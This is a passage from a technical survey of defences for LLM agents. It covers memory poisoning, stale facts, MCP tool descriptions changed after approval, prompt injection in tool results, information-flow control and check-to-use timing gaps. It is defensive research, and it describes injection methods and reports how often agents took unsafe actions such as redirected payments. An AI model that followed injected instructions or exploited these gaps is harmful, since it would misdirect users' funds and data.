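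Motwani also ran the test without planted items. With enforcement, the agent completed 86% of requests correctly without involving the user, whichever model it ran on. This was 3 to 14 points lower than without enforcement. Each legitimate fact from outside required one exchange with the user, after which the harness treated the fact as the user's own.

Labels without enforcement were more disruptive for the models that respected them, with drops of up to 30 points. When the harness merged the user's answer with an untrusted note, the merged note took the lower trust level and the earlier expiry date, so the agent later had to ask the user again. The enforced version avoided this by never merging trusted and untrusted notes.

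A label must stay with information each time the model rewrites it. If the model reads an email and writes a note about it, the note must inherit the email's label, or it will look like the agent's own knowledge. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) keeps a graph of which memories influenced each new one, so that an untrusted origin remains attached to whatever the model derives from it. It also signs each entry cryptographically, but a signature proves that an authorised component wrote the entry, not that the entry is true (*Proof-of-Execution Memory*, 2026).

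The harness can detect edits by storing a hash, a short value that is computed from the text and changes if the text does. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) sketches a memory record with a signed hash of its contents and a chain of origin leading back to the user's request. If the monitor saves the hash of the version it approved, the harness can refuse any other version at retrieval. Merging or summarising produces a new text, which needs a new check.

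Neither measure would have prevented the June payment, because the manager was a trusted source and nobody edited the note. Origin labels might prolong the error. Under Motwani's enforced rules, a value the user stated outranks any other, which stops a planted email from changing the account but also blocks the supplier's genuine notice of a change. The experiment did not include this case, because its legitimate outside facts concerned only details the user had never given.

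### Facts that go stale without an attacker

An agent that learns a fact has changed may still retrieve the old version. Murshed (2026), in *StaleBench*, collected 892 real facts that had changed, such as which team an athlete plays for, and stored each version as a separate statement. In a test on 468 of them, similarity search put an outdated version first for 53% of questions. Both versions name the person in the question, so they match it about equally well.

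Sorting the two closest matches by date put the current version first 92.5% of the time, but the outdated version was still in the prompt. Of the two models that answered from these results, one fell from 55.8% to 32.9% accuracy and the other improved from 61.1% to 67.7%. Adding the year to each statement in the prompt brought both models to about 95%, with or without the sorting.

The harness can instead overwrite the old version, which gave about 98% accuracy even without dates. To do this, it must first detect that two statements describe the same fact. A method that matched full names put the current version first 97% of the time, but this fell to 17% when later statements used short forms of the names. An accounts agent could have the same problem if the manager uses a supplier's full name in one message and an abbreviation in the next.

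Many memory systems keep an outdated fact and mark it as invalid, which preserves the history. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested whether the mark has any effect. They gave five systems a revoked policy and its replacement, then let nine models choose an action in nine scenarios. Graphiti returned the revoked policy by default, and Mem0 returned it after the researchers switched off its usual filter. Both ranked it above the replacement in every scenario. Agents using these two systems took the unsafe action in 43.1% of 1,620 trials.

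An instruction to disregard superseded facts only reduced this to 37.2%, because the prompt contained the text of both policies but not the mark that distinguished them. No unsafe actions occurred when the system filtered out marked records before retrieval. An origin check would have passed all these records, since the organisation had written them itself.

The filter works only if the revoked fact has been marked. When Shen and colleagues supplied the change as ordinary text, Graphiti recorded the revocation in four of nine scenarios and another system, Zep, in six. The other three systems recorded none. For unrecorded revocations, the researchers built a guard that checks the retrieved facts for contradictions and withholds the older fact. When the change was supplied as ordinary text, the guard also withheld 22 of 132 current records across the configurations tested. An earlier version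 used the order of the search results to decide which of two facts was older. On a system that supplied no dates, it kept the revoked policy and withheld the current one, raising the rate of unsafe actions from 0% to 100%.

A contradiction may also be implied. If the manager mentions that another company has taken over the supplier, the old account becomes doubtful, even though nobody mentioned it. *STALE* (2026) tests whether agents notice such changes. When Goel and colleagues ran it, four systems that retrieve selected memories scored between 36% and 57%, while a simple set-up that put the recent history into the prompt scored 70%.

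If a supplier changes banks and nobody tells the agent, its memory contains no evidence of the change. Putting an expiry date on the saved account details limits how long the error can last, but the supplier can change banks the day after the agent saves them, and a short limit deletes many facts that are still true. For details as important as an account number, it is safer to store a reference to the supplier's official record and look up the account before each payment.

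### Quarantine and repair

A harness can quarantine a new item until more evidence supports it. *Before It Persists* describes a system that stores observations as evidence and promotes them to lasting beliefs only when they have enough independent support and no conflicts. An account number from one email would stay stored as evidence until another source confirmed it.

Once a bad item is in memory, its recorded origin helps find other items from the same source. In a test of seven recovery procedures reported in *memorywire* (2026), deleting everything from untrusted sources worked best. No automatic procedure could handle a harmful instruction inside an otherwise correct note from a trusted source, because deleting the note also deleted the useful fact in it. The paper proposes quarantining such notes for a person to review.

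The harness also has to find the conclusions that the agent drew from the bad item. *PACMI* (2026) tests this with chains of three memories in which a stale fact supports a claim and the claim supports a decision. For instance, if the agent had noted that payments to the supplier incur no foreign transfer fee, that note would need review when the supplier moved to a foreign bank. In one case in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026), several repair methods deleted the faulty memories, but the agent still gave a wrong answer. The successful repair also repeated the look-up and the steps that had relied on those memories.

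Even a simple correction by the user often fails. Goel and colleagues asked agents with five different memory set-ups to change facts the agents had been shown to know, and none made more than 3.7% of the requested changes. The best system carried out 47% of requests to delete a fact. These results depend partly on how the researchers connected each system, but they support giving users a screen where they can edit stored entries directly. A manager who only tells the agent about the supplier's new account can't assume that the old one is no longer stored.

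## Tools that change after approval, and the results they return

Looking up an account number before each payment keeps the agent from relying on a stale memory, but the agent then depends on the look-up tool. The tool's description may change after somebody has approved the tool, and each result it returns is text that nobody has checked.

### Approving a tool by its name

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. Each provider supplies a server, a program that runs on the user's machine or at a remote address, and the harness contains a client that connects to it. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current specification, the client requests a list of tools. The server returns a definition of each one, which contains its name, a plain-language description, a schema of the inputs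 it accepts, and optional annotations about its behaviour. When the model picks a tool, the client sends the server the tool's name and the inputs.

A server's list of tools may change over time. The server should notify clients that have subscribed to such changes, but a client may reuse its copy of the list for a period that the server suggests. The July 2026 revision made this period a required field (Model Context Protocol, 2026), and the specification's example sets it to five minutes. During that period, the server may already be offering different tools from those in the client's copy.

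Suppose the accounts office approves a tool named pay_invoice after reading its description. A month later, the provider adds a sentence that tells the model to attach the supplier's correspondence to every payment. The name is still on the office's approved list, so the harness gives the model the new description without asking anyone. The Unix program made the same mistake when it checked a path name and then opened whatever file the name led to. *The MCP Tool List Grew Mid-Session and Your Agent Called a Tool* (tianpan.co, 2026) points out that a tool call also doesn't identify which version of the tool list the client read, so the server can't tell whether the model chose the tool from an old description.

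*ETDI* (2025), a proposal for securing tool definitions, reports that clients typically don't fetch and verify a tool's full definition again before each call. *MCP-38* (2026) reports that, as of March 2026, clients didn't alert users when a definition changed.

A client can also miss the change. In *MCP*, a thread on the forum of the code editor Cursor, users reported that the editor ignored notices of a changed tool list during a session. They mostly complained about missing tools, because some servers offer their full set only after the user logs in. Restarting the session made the new tools available. The general fix is for the client to refetch the list whenever it receives a notice. However, this also brings changed descriptions into the prompt sooner, so the client has to compare them with the approved versions before adding them.

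Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, measured how often servers in the public MCP registry change. The registry held 21,643 servers in August 2026, and 8,900 of them had published more than one version. About 51% of those 8,900 had changed their description, software packages or network address. About 41% had made at least one silent change, such as a rewritten description under the same identifiers, and 370 servers had moved to a different host under the same name. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor a client can tell a migration from a takeover.

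The registry doesn't store the definitions of individual tools, so the census probably understates how much they change. The census's scan of the source code of 14,353 servers found no overt hidden instructions in tool descriptions, but a pattern-based scanner would miss disguised ones.

### Pinning, signing and asking again

The simplest remedy is pinning. When the user approves a tool, the client saves a hash of its definition and refuses any definition with a different hash until the user approves the change. The hash has to cover everything the model receives, including the descriptions of individual inputs. In a small test in the developer jkelly-dev1's *hardened-mcp-server*, a hash of only what the approval dialog showed caught one of eight changes.

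A signature adds evidence of who wrote the definition. *ETDI* proposes providing that evidence through OAuth, a widely used standard for granting access to online services. But a provider can also sign a harmful update, so the client still needs to know which version the user approved.

Another proposal would require servers to publish a hash for every tool. It was still open on 1 May 2026, according to MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026), and the tool definition in the July specification has no field for such a hash. tianpan.co suggests that a call could also carry the hash of the tool list the client read, so that the server could reject a call based on an old list, much as version tags work for web documents. This prevents accidental use of an old list if the server is honest, but a dishonest server can still accept the call.

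The current Model Context Protocol specification leaves most checks on tools and their results to the client. Clients must treat a tool's annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, so a provider's claim that its tool is harmless should not be enough on its own. Clients should also ask the user to confirm sensitive operations, show the user a tool's inputs before calling the server, and validate results before passing them to the model. The protocol's rules for tools don't require clients to save a hash, verify a signature or renew an approval after a change.

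Renewed approval could become a burden. Among servers in the census that changed, the median gap between changed versions was one day, and most edits were presumably harmless. Kraishan recommends that a move to another host always require new consent, and that the registry publish the differences between versions so that clients can alert users. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026), which followed a registry for 89 days, found that re-auditing only the servers that have changed often before misses too many changed descriptions. It recommends tying approval to the content and checking the whole registry regularly.

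### When the description stays the same

A hash of a tool's definition can't detect a change in what the tool does. The provider of a remote tool can replace the program behind it without changing its description. Pinning the version of the server's software helps only partly. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly sent the same requests to 59 real tools over eleven weeks, with the server versions pinned, and seven tools began to give different responses. Three were weather tools whose content had been legitimately updated. Another three changed after a reinstallation brought in a different version of a software library. None of the changes showed signs of malice.

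ProbeID tests behaviour directly. When the user approves a tool, the system records its responses to as many as 512 generated inputs. Later it sends the tool a secret selection of those inputs and compares the responses, ignoring details such as timestamps that normally vary. If a changed tool gives different answers on a fraction φ of inputs, the chance that m random probes reveal the change is:

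1 − (1 − φ)^m

When φ is 5%, eight probes detect the change about 34% of the time, and 32 probes detect it about 81% of the time. A tool that misbehaved only for one supplier in thousands would usually pass.

Chen and colleagues tested the system on 16 agent tasks in which altered tools returned some wrong values. Without probing, 15 tasks received at least one wrong value. Probing with every recorded input reduced this to nine, and the remaining errors came from two tools whose changes no probe reached. The agent's measured task success was 100% in every condition, so a developer who monitored only that score would not have noticed the wrong values.

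Each check needed up to 512 calls, which can take minutes on a slow tool, although a stricter comparison caught the same tools with far fewer calls. Probing also leaves a check-to-use gap of its own, because a server that recognises the probes can answer them correctly and behave differently afterwards. It doesn't detect a tool that returns the right answers but secretly copies the data elsewhere. Because a probe runs the tool, the accounts office could test a payment tool only in an isolated sandbox where no real money moves.

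### Screening what a tool returns

Even a tool that hasn't changed supplies new text with every call, and no earlier approval covers that text. One defence is to run a monitor on each result before the harness adds it to the prompt. Liu tested detectors on harmless results from AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for studying prompt injection in agents that use email, banking and similar tools. Two detectors, ProtectAI v2 and PIGuard, flagged about 30% of the results. Because one false alarm can stop a whole task, they would have stopped 69% and 60% of tasks, respectively. If each result has a 30% chance of a false alarm and the alarms are independent, a task with three results has a 1 − 0.7³, or 66%, chance of at least one.

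Other detectors did much better, and one flagged none of the AgentDojo results. A detector's false positive rate on ordinary text doesn't predict its rate on tool results. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 67% of the results in a second agent benchmark. The flagged results were routine output, such as the confirmation of a password change, and contained no instructions. A company therefore has to test a detector on the output of its own tools.

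A second approach labels the result's origin and leaves the model to take it into account. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) compares several defences on AgentDojo, using published runs of a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Without a defence, 45.7% of attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 67.1% of tasks when there was no attack. Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so that the model can recognise it, reduced attack success only to 40.2%. Repeating the user's request reduced it to 25.4% and raised task completion to 82.9%. A detector reduced attack success to 7.9%, but task completion fell to 42.1%.

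Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSE*, compared such defences on agents that work through a command shell. They hid instructions in file names, file contents, configuration files, terminal output and archives. Across 19 models and 26,220 undefended runs, an average of 19.6% of attacks succeeded. They then tested the defences on five models, using tasks they had chosen because agents were especially vulnerable on them:

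| Defence | Average attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 58.2% |
| Instruction to obey only the user's task, with a reminder after every result | 14.3% |
| Markers around each result that name its origin | 25.7% |
| Paraphrase of each result into neutral language | 41.9% |
| Qwen Guard, a separate monitor | 43.8% |
| Llama Guard, a separate monitor | 44.0% |

The two monitors probably do poorly here because their developers built them to recognise harmful conversation, and an instruction in a configuration file doesn't resemble that. Paraphrasing made two models more vulnerable, perhaps because it rewords an instruction without removing it.

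The most effective defence raised completion of the user's task by 42.4 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite but lowered it by 16.9 points for Gemma 3 12B. Origin markers lowered Gemma's completion rate by 18.3 points. These comparisons are rough, because some defences ran on only part of the task set. The reported attack success rates may also be too low. A language model classified the attacks as successful or not, and in a sample weighted towards disputed cases, it missed 24 of the 60 runs that human reviewers considered compromised.

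Training the model to resist injections also worked. Nguyen and colleagues compared two models trained this way, called Meta-SecAlign, with the Llama models they were built from. Attack success fell from 25.8% to 11.5% for the smaller model and from 29.6% to 7.8% for the larger one. However, as with origin labels on memories, protection depends on how the model responds in each case.

### Restricting what untrusted data can influence

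A harness can instead limit what the agent can do after it reads untrusted text. In *NetInjectBench* (2026), which simulates computer network management, agents took an unsafe action in 82.5% of undefended attacks and in 18.3% with spotlighting. A fixed list of permitted actions reduced the rate to 5%. Agents took no unsafe actions in the tests when a program allowed risky changes only if trusted records authorised them. That result assumes that an attacker can't alter those records.

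AgentDojo's tool filter works on the same principle. Before the agent starts, a model reads the user's request and selects the tools needed for it. With the filter, only 6.5% of attacks succeeded, and task completion stayed about the same, at 69.7%. But the filter can't remove a tool the task requires, so the accounts agent must keep the payment tool, which an attacker would try to use through an injection in the invoice.

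Information-flow control regulates how an agent uses the tools it keeps. Each piece of data carries one label for whether its source is trusted and another for who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result is trusted only if both were, and its permitted readers are those who could read both. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a summary of the two. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) sets out two rules that the harness can apply to each tool call. A consequential action may proceed only if everything that influenced it is trusted, and the agent may send data out only if every recipient is a permitted reader.

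As with enforced labels on memories, the harness doesn't evaluate the content. If the rules forbid untrusted data from influencing a payment, it will block a legitimate invoice as well as a poisoned one.

CaMeL and FIDES are two such designs. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes how CaMeL separates planning from data processing. In the accounts office, one model would use only the manager's request to plan the look-up, the comparison and the payment. A second model, which can't call tools, would extract the amount and account number from the invoice. An interpreter would run the plan, track which values depend on which sources, and check the policy at every tool call. Text in the invoice couldn't add a step to the plan, but it could supply a false account number, so the policy would have to state whether a payment may depend on an account number taken from an invoice.

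FIDES keeps the usual agent loop, tracks labels through it, and can hide untrusted results from the planning model. Microsoft added it to its Agent Framework in May 2026, as it announced in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026). According to Microsoft's documentation, FIDES is experimental and its checks run before a sensitive tool does.

These designs are better suited to tools with predictable effects than to a command shell, where one command can start other programs and change many files. Nguyen and colleagues adapted CaMeL's central idea into a filter on shell commands, and attack success did not measurably change for any of five models. They adapted Progent, which restricts each task to a list of permitted operations, in the same way. It gave no measurable protection either, and on one model attack success rose from 6.5% to 27.1%. Neither test covered the original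 designs, and the CaMeL version lacked the separate planner and interpreter.

Flowsh, from Microsoft researchers, is a shell that checks what a command does as it runs. It records which files and network responses the command reads, and combines their labels. File changes go into a temporary layer, and the shell applies them only if the labels permit it or the user approves. It checks network requests before sending them, because they can't be undone. It also stores labels with the files, so untrusted text is still marked as untrusted when the agent rereads it in a later session.

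Kim and colleagues compared it with three sandboxes and with a simpler system that tracked labels only in the agent's context. Each ran 17 office tasks three times. In one condition, an ideal approver refused every action that an attack had influenced and allowed everything else. In the other, nobody was available to approve anything. The tests assumed the worst case, in which an attacker controls the model completely once the model has read the injected text.

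| System | Tasks completed, with approver | Approval requests per completed task | Tasks completed, no approver | Attacks that succeeded, no approver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox | 96.1% | 6.7 | 94.1% | 100% |
| Standard sandbox | 76.5% | 5.7 | 76.5% | 7.7% |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 0 | 47.1% | 0% |
| Labels on the agent's context only | 60.8% | 1.8 | 35.3% | 0% |
| Flowsh | 88.2% | 1.2 | 58.8% | 0% |

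With an ideal approver, Flowsh completed nearly as many tasks as the lax sandbox and made less than a fifth as many requests. A real person would make mistakes that this approver did not. Without an approver, the agent completed all 24 runs of tasks that needed only trusted data or only public data, but just 6 of the 27 that needed both untrusted and confidential data, as paying an invoice does. Flowsh took 0.4 to 1 second per command, compared with less than 0.1 second for the lax sandbox.

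### Recovering after an untrusted read

Much of the lost work comes from labels accumulating. Once the agent reads one untrusted page, the simplest systems treat everything it does afterwards as untrusted. *Sightline* (2026) describes part of this problem as "label creep", when a tool call inherits labels from inputs that did not affect it. Its method estimates which inputs did affect the call and keeps only their labels. In its tests, dropping the other labels did not let any attack pass an integrity check, but the remaining labels are only as reliable as the estimate.

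In *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026), the agent starts a temporary copy of itself to read an untrusted page. The copy may return only values of a fixed form, such as a whole number within set limits or one of several listed options, and the harness then discards the rest of the copy's conversation. The main agent never receives the page's text. However, the copy can still return a false value in the correct form, such as an attacker's account number with as many digits as the supplier's.

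APPA checks every tool call twice. Before the call, it works out which labels the agent's data would have afterwards. Checking only the current labels would miss the risk from a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it in a single operation, because there is nothing confidential to find before the read. When the result arrives, APPA checks it before it enters the prompt, because a tool may return something that doesn't match its definition.

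Agents with APPA completed 535 of 600 runs across 20 simulated corporate scenarios and three models, and no attack succeeded. Without enforcement, agents completed 90% to 92.5% of runs, but 30% to 39.5% of attacks succeeded. With GPT-5.6 Luna, completion fell from 88% to 56.5% without the temporary copies, and to 35% without the system's suggestions for resolving a block. Kravchenko and colleagues also tested two FIDES configurations, in which agents completed 36% to 46% of runs and 26% to 35% of attacks succeeded. The policies in those configurations lacked several rules that the scenarios tested, so these results are weak evidence about FIDES in general.

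Some tasks cannot satisfy a strict policy. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) tested an information-flow design on AgentDojo's banking tasks and found that certain classes of task required weaker defences. Its method makes the developer state each exception explicitly. Paying the invoice needs such an exception, because an outside document has to influence a payment. The office could let the invoice supply the amount, which the manager's 600-dollar limit caps, but require the account number to come from the company's own supplier record.

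## Actions chosen from a page or record that has since changed

Suppose the accounts office takes account numbers only from its own supplier record. The agent reads the record, the model spends several seconds choosing the next action, and the harness sends the payment. If a colleague corrects the record in those seconds, the payment still relies on what the agent read earlier. The agent did the checking itself when it read the record, and no separate monitor approved anything.

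Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, define this failure for agents that operate a web browser. Let s_c be the state of the page at check time, when the agent captures it, and let s_u be its state at use time, when the action takes effect. Bind(a, s) is the concrete element or value that action a refers to in state s. The failure occurs when:

s_c ≠ s_u and Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u)

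The second inequality implies the first, so only the second is needed. If the action is a click at a fixed point on the screen, and a banner has pushed the page down, the same click now lands on a different button. If the action is to pay the account in the supplier's record, and somebody has changed the account in that record, the same action now sends the money to a different account.

A change in what an action refers to doesn't always make the action wrong. If a ticket price rises from $500 to $510, a user who set a limit of $600 still wants the ticket. An action can also become wrong when the page hasn't changed, as when a one-time login code expires but stays on the screen. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) write down the conditions that make an action safe and test whether those conditions still hold at the moment of the write. A defence that stops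 the agent whenever a value has changed will block some actions that pass this test.

### Gaps between two tool calls

Lilienthal and Hong built TOCTOU-Bench from the 97 tasks in AgentDojo. They removed the injection tasks and those with fewer than two tool calls, since a check and a later use require at least two. This left 66 tasks in simulated banking, workplace chat, travel and office settings. They read each task's reference sequence of tool calls and labelled the task vulnerable if a later call depended on information from an earlier call still being current. They gave 56 tasks this label, which means only that a change between the calls could matter.

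Lilienthal and Hong's first defence has a model rewrite the user's request before the agent plans. For example, a request to check whether a record is available and then update it becomes a request to update the record only if it is still valid at that moment. Rewriting reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53 and made no safe task vulnerable. They think the original requests were too explicit to leave the agent much choice of tools. Rewording also can't combine two tools into one, so an agent with separate tools for reading and writing still has to call both.

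The second defence is a monitor that looks for risky pairs of calls. GPT-4o read the tool descriptions and labelled every ordered pair that could form a check and a use. The monitor then followed the agent's calls and halted any that would complete a labelled pair. It detected 25% of the vulnerable cases in the reference sequences and 14% in the plans the agent produced. It scored 0.62 on the reference sequences and 0.57 on the agent's plans on a standard measure of how well a detector separates two groups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The tool descriptions alone were not enough, because whether a second call depends on the first is often clear only from the user's request.

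The third defence, tool fusing, replaces a risky pair of tools with one that performs both operations. In the chat tasks, this cut the average time between the two operations from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds because the model no longer had to interpret the first result before calling the second tool.

The published logs show that this figure overstates the benefit. In one run, the user asks the agent to find the channel where Alice asked about a coffee mug and to reply there. The agent lists the channels, reads the messages, picks a channel and writes its reply. The monitor then recognises a risky pair and replaces the reply with a fused tool that lists the channels again and sends the message. The model chose the channel from the earlier look-up, and the log records no comparison between that look-up and the new one. An accounts agent could have the same problem. A fused tool that fetches the invoice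 again and immediately pays it would do so whether the amount was 540 or 640 dollars, unless the tool itself contained the manager's limit.

With all three defences together, the share of executed runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. On 66 tasks, that would be a drop from about eight runs to five. Lilienthal and Hong labelled 85% of the tasks as vulnerable, and they don't explain how that fits with the 12%. Their agent also ran on GPT-4o, now an old model, and newer models may plan differently.

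There are few other studies to compare it with. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a July 2026 survey, placed two papers in its check-to-use category, this one and the browser study by Jiang and colleagues.

### Pages that change while the agent plans

Jiang and colleagues built DynWeb, a benchmark of nine constructed pages that change on a fixed schedule while the agent works. They added five tasks on real websites, including eBay, Amazon and Google Sheets, and ran ten open-source agents on all 14 cases.

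| What changes | Example | Cases | Agents that failed every case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | A subscription pop-up covers the link to an article | 5 | 7 of 10 |
| Data | A ticket rises from $500 to $700 after the agent, told to pay at most $600, has read the price | 7 | 10 of 10 |
| Validity | A one-time login code expires before the agent submits it | 2 | 10 of 10 |

The other three agents, Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use, passed all five layout cases. They act on an element through a reference to it in the page's structure, so the click goes to the same element even if it has moved. If the element has disappeared, the action usually fails. The seven agents that failed click at screen coordinates, so the click lands on whatever is there at the time. The difference is like that between a Unix file descriptor, which stays bound to one file, and a path name, which can later lead to a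 different file.

How an agent reads the page matters less than how it clicks. Midscene, an agent that reads the page's structure but clicks at coordinates, failed every layout case.

Element references didn't help with the other two kinds of change. When the ticket price rises, the Buy button stays the same, so an agent that holds a reference to it still clicks it, even though the agent decided to buy at the old price. When a code expires, the agent types it correctly into the right field, but the server rejects it. An agent that always takes longer to plan than a code remains valid can keep requesting new codes without ever logging in.

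DynWeb schedules its changes to occur while agents are planning, so its results show what agents do when a change arrives but are little evidence of how often such changes happen on ordinary sites. Some of the failures are also mild. In two of the real-world tasks, agents must report the current price of Apple shares or Bitcoin, and any outdated figure counts as a failure, though a price that is seconds old would harm few users.

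Outdated views of the screen also contribute to everyday errors. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) traced 26.3% of the failures it examined to evidence about the screen that was nonexistent, stale or not tied to the live target. The figure doesn't separate stale evidence from evidence that was wrong from the start.

### Checking again just before the action

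Jiang and colleagues' defence is a form of pre-execution validation that works as follows:

1. When the agent captures the page, the harness attaches two observers that are built into the browser. One records added or removed elements, changed text and changed attributes, such as a link's address or whether a button is disabled. The other records changes in the size of visible elements.
2. The observers log changes while the model plans.
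3. Just before the action, the harness reads both logs.
4. If the logs are empty, the harness carries out the action. Otherwise it abandons the action and alerts the user.

The researchers added this validation to OpenAI's sample browser agent, which had failed all 14 cases, and ran each case ten times. They counted a case as a failure if the agent acted wrongly in any of the ten runs. With validation, the agent failed none of the 14 cases. A warning in the system prompt to be careful about page updates had no measurable effect, since the agent still chose its action from an old view of the page. Validation added less than 0.05 seconds per step, while the model typically took 5 to 15 seconds to reason.

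A window of about 0.13 seconds remains. The harness reads the logs and performs the click as two separate commands, and the browser delivers its records of changes with a slight delay.

Jiang and colleagues scored whether the agent took the wrong action, so the score of 0% also doesn't show whether it finished the task. Every DynWeb case contains a change, so a harness that gives up after any change was likely to do well. When a login code expires, for example, the defence stops the agent from submitting it, but the user still isn't logged in.

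Desktop agents have a similar gap. In *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, Wenpeng Xu (2026) timed an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 across ten tasks. The delay between the screenshot and the resulting action averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23. Xu's defence takes a new screenshot just before the action and compares the area around the click, the whole screen and the list of open windows with their earlier states. It stopped the action in all 180 trials in which someone had tampered with the visible windows. It took less than 0.1 seconds and produced no false positives. However, it stopped almost none of the actions when the change left the screen looking the same, because it compares only images and the list of open windows.

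*Hybrid Computer Use* (2026) describes a system that relies on the model instead of the user to respond when the screen has changed. If the agent refers to an element, the system looks it up again immediately before acting. It rejects the action if the element is missing, ambiguous or replaced, and never substitutes an element with a similar name. If the agent gives coordinates, the system checks whether the windows are still arranged as they were in the last screenshot. If they aren't, it blocks the click and returns a new screenshot so the model can choose again.

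Google has built a similar check into its Chrome browser. In the source code of Chromium (2025), Chrome's open-source base, each of the browser agent's tools can run a step called TimeOfUseValidation, which compares the live page with the agent's last observation. According to a comment in the code, the step is synchronous, so the browser's state cannot change between the check and the start of the tool. Chromium also has separate error codes for a target element that has changed and one that is gone.

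Before a click at coordinates, Chromium checks that the element now at that point is the one observed earlier or part of it. Before a click on a specified element, it checks that nothing covers the element. If either check finds a mismatch, Chromium stops the click only if a feature flag is enabled. Otherwise it logs the mismatch and clicks anyway. According to a developer's note in Chromium, the check can't run if there is no previous observation. Neither check compares the text on the page, so a Buy button would pass even if the price next to it had risen.

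### How often a change hits the window

The benefit of a shorter window depends on how changes arrive. Suppose that changes relevant to the agent's next action occur at random, independently of one another and of the agent, at an average rate of λ per second. The chance of at least one change in a window of w seconds is:

1 − e^(−λw)

If relevant changes come once a minute on average, λ is 1/60 per second. The chance that a change occurs during a 10-second window is then 15%, compared with 0.2% for a 0.13-second window. Over a 20-step task with one window per step, the chance of at least one such change is 96% with 10-second windows and 4% with 0.13-second windows.

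The formula assumes that changes happen independently of what the agent is doing, which is false if someone chooses when to make them. Without validation, a person who controls the page doesn't need good timing, because a change at almost any point in the planning period will work. Validation makes this much harder because the person has to predict when planning will end, but success still doesn't depend on chance alone, as it would if the page changed at random once a minute.

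Jiang and colleagues tested how hard it is to time a page change with only a rough estimate of how long the agent will plan. They tried two ways of choosing the moment. In 1,000 trials, one succeeded twice and the other three times. In their simplified model, planning time is spread evenly over a range of length r, and the best possible timing succeeds with probability w/r when the window's length, w, is less than r. With a window of 0.13 seconds and a range of 5 seconds, that is 2.6%, about ten times the rate they observed. They note that real planning times and windows vary more than the model assumes.

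The model also shows that the protection depends on the agent's timing being hard to predict. If the agent were faster and its planning time varied by only 0.2 seconds, the limit would rise from 2.6% to 65% with the same window. An engineer who makes the agent faster may therefore weaken the protection without noticing.

Zheng and colleagues' experiments show the same contrast in a database. One of their set-ups reads a record, checks it, and then writes to it in a separate command. When other programs made changes at random times, at most 0.2% of attempts ended in an unsafe write. When the researchers placed a change between the check and the write in every trial, the rate was 45.5%, the same as with no check.

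The assumption of independence can also fail by accident. A busy system may slow the agent down and produce more changes, so that long windows coincide with frequent changes. In the 2025 AWS failure, one copy of a program was unusually slow just as another was applying newer plans.

### What it costs to stop after any change

A harness that abandons an action after any change on the page, relevant or not, completes a step only if the page does not change during the window. Under the same random model, the chance of completing a step on any one attempt is e^(−λw), and the average number of attempts per step is e^(λw), where λ is now the rate of all changes. With a 10-second window, the agent needs an average of 1.2 attempts if the page changes once a minute, 2.7 if it changes every ten seconds, and 148 if it changes every two seconds. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that advertisements and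 other moving parts of a page can trigger needless pauses. They suggest that website designers keep controls stable and separate them from advertising.

Trying again takes time, and the page may change again in the meantime. Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, measured this with small tasks such as clicking a moving balloon. They compared three responses to a change on the screen: keeping the original action, restarting the model with a new screenshot, and updating only the click position or the typed code. The table gives the number of successes in 100 trials with the model Qwen3.8-27B.

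| Change while the model is choosing | Keep the action | Restart the model | Update the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon drifts at 2 pixels per second | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon drifts at 4 pixels per second | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon jumps once, then stays still | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| Login code changes once | 0 | 98 | 100 |

In the first row, the original click would always have hit the slow balloon, but the click after restarting always missed because the second model call added too much delay. Restarting added as much as 6.1 seconds, while an update took about a millisecond. Restarting was reliable when the screen changed once and then stayed still. It also succeeded in every trial when the balloon drifted at only 1 pixel per second, but so did the original click.

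Updating is suitable when the change affects where to click or what to type, and the action itself is still right. It would be dangerous for the invoice, because if the harness replaced 540 with 640 and paid, the payment would match the current invoice but break the manager's limit. In a similar task from Chen and Wang, a trading signal reversed while the model was planning, and the agent had to make a new decision. Their updates are also specific to each task, so a developer has to work out in advance which parts of an action may safely change.

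Zheng and colleagues measured how much work is lost when a system can't distinguish harmless changes from harmful ones. They used 16 operations on computer infrastructure, such as restarting a failed job or granting an approved role, and paired each harmful change with a harmless one. For example, a data snapshot ready for release might fail a validation test before the agent releases it, or it might only gain a new entry in its audit record. They ran the operations on a real database with three kinds of guard.

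| The guard blocks the write if | Harmless changes that led to a block | Actions safely completed |
|---|---|---|
| Anything in the system has changed | 100% | 29.0% |
| The record's version number has changed | 80% | 38.1% |
| A stated safety condition no longer holds | 0% | 74.4% |

None of the three guards let an unsafe write through in these tests. Without a guard, 45.5% of writes were unsafe. The completion figures include cases where another program had already produced the intended result, and the researchers chose the mix of harmless and harmful changes. A company's own figures would depend on how its records usually change, but the three guards should rank in the same order wherever harmless changes are common.

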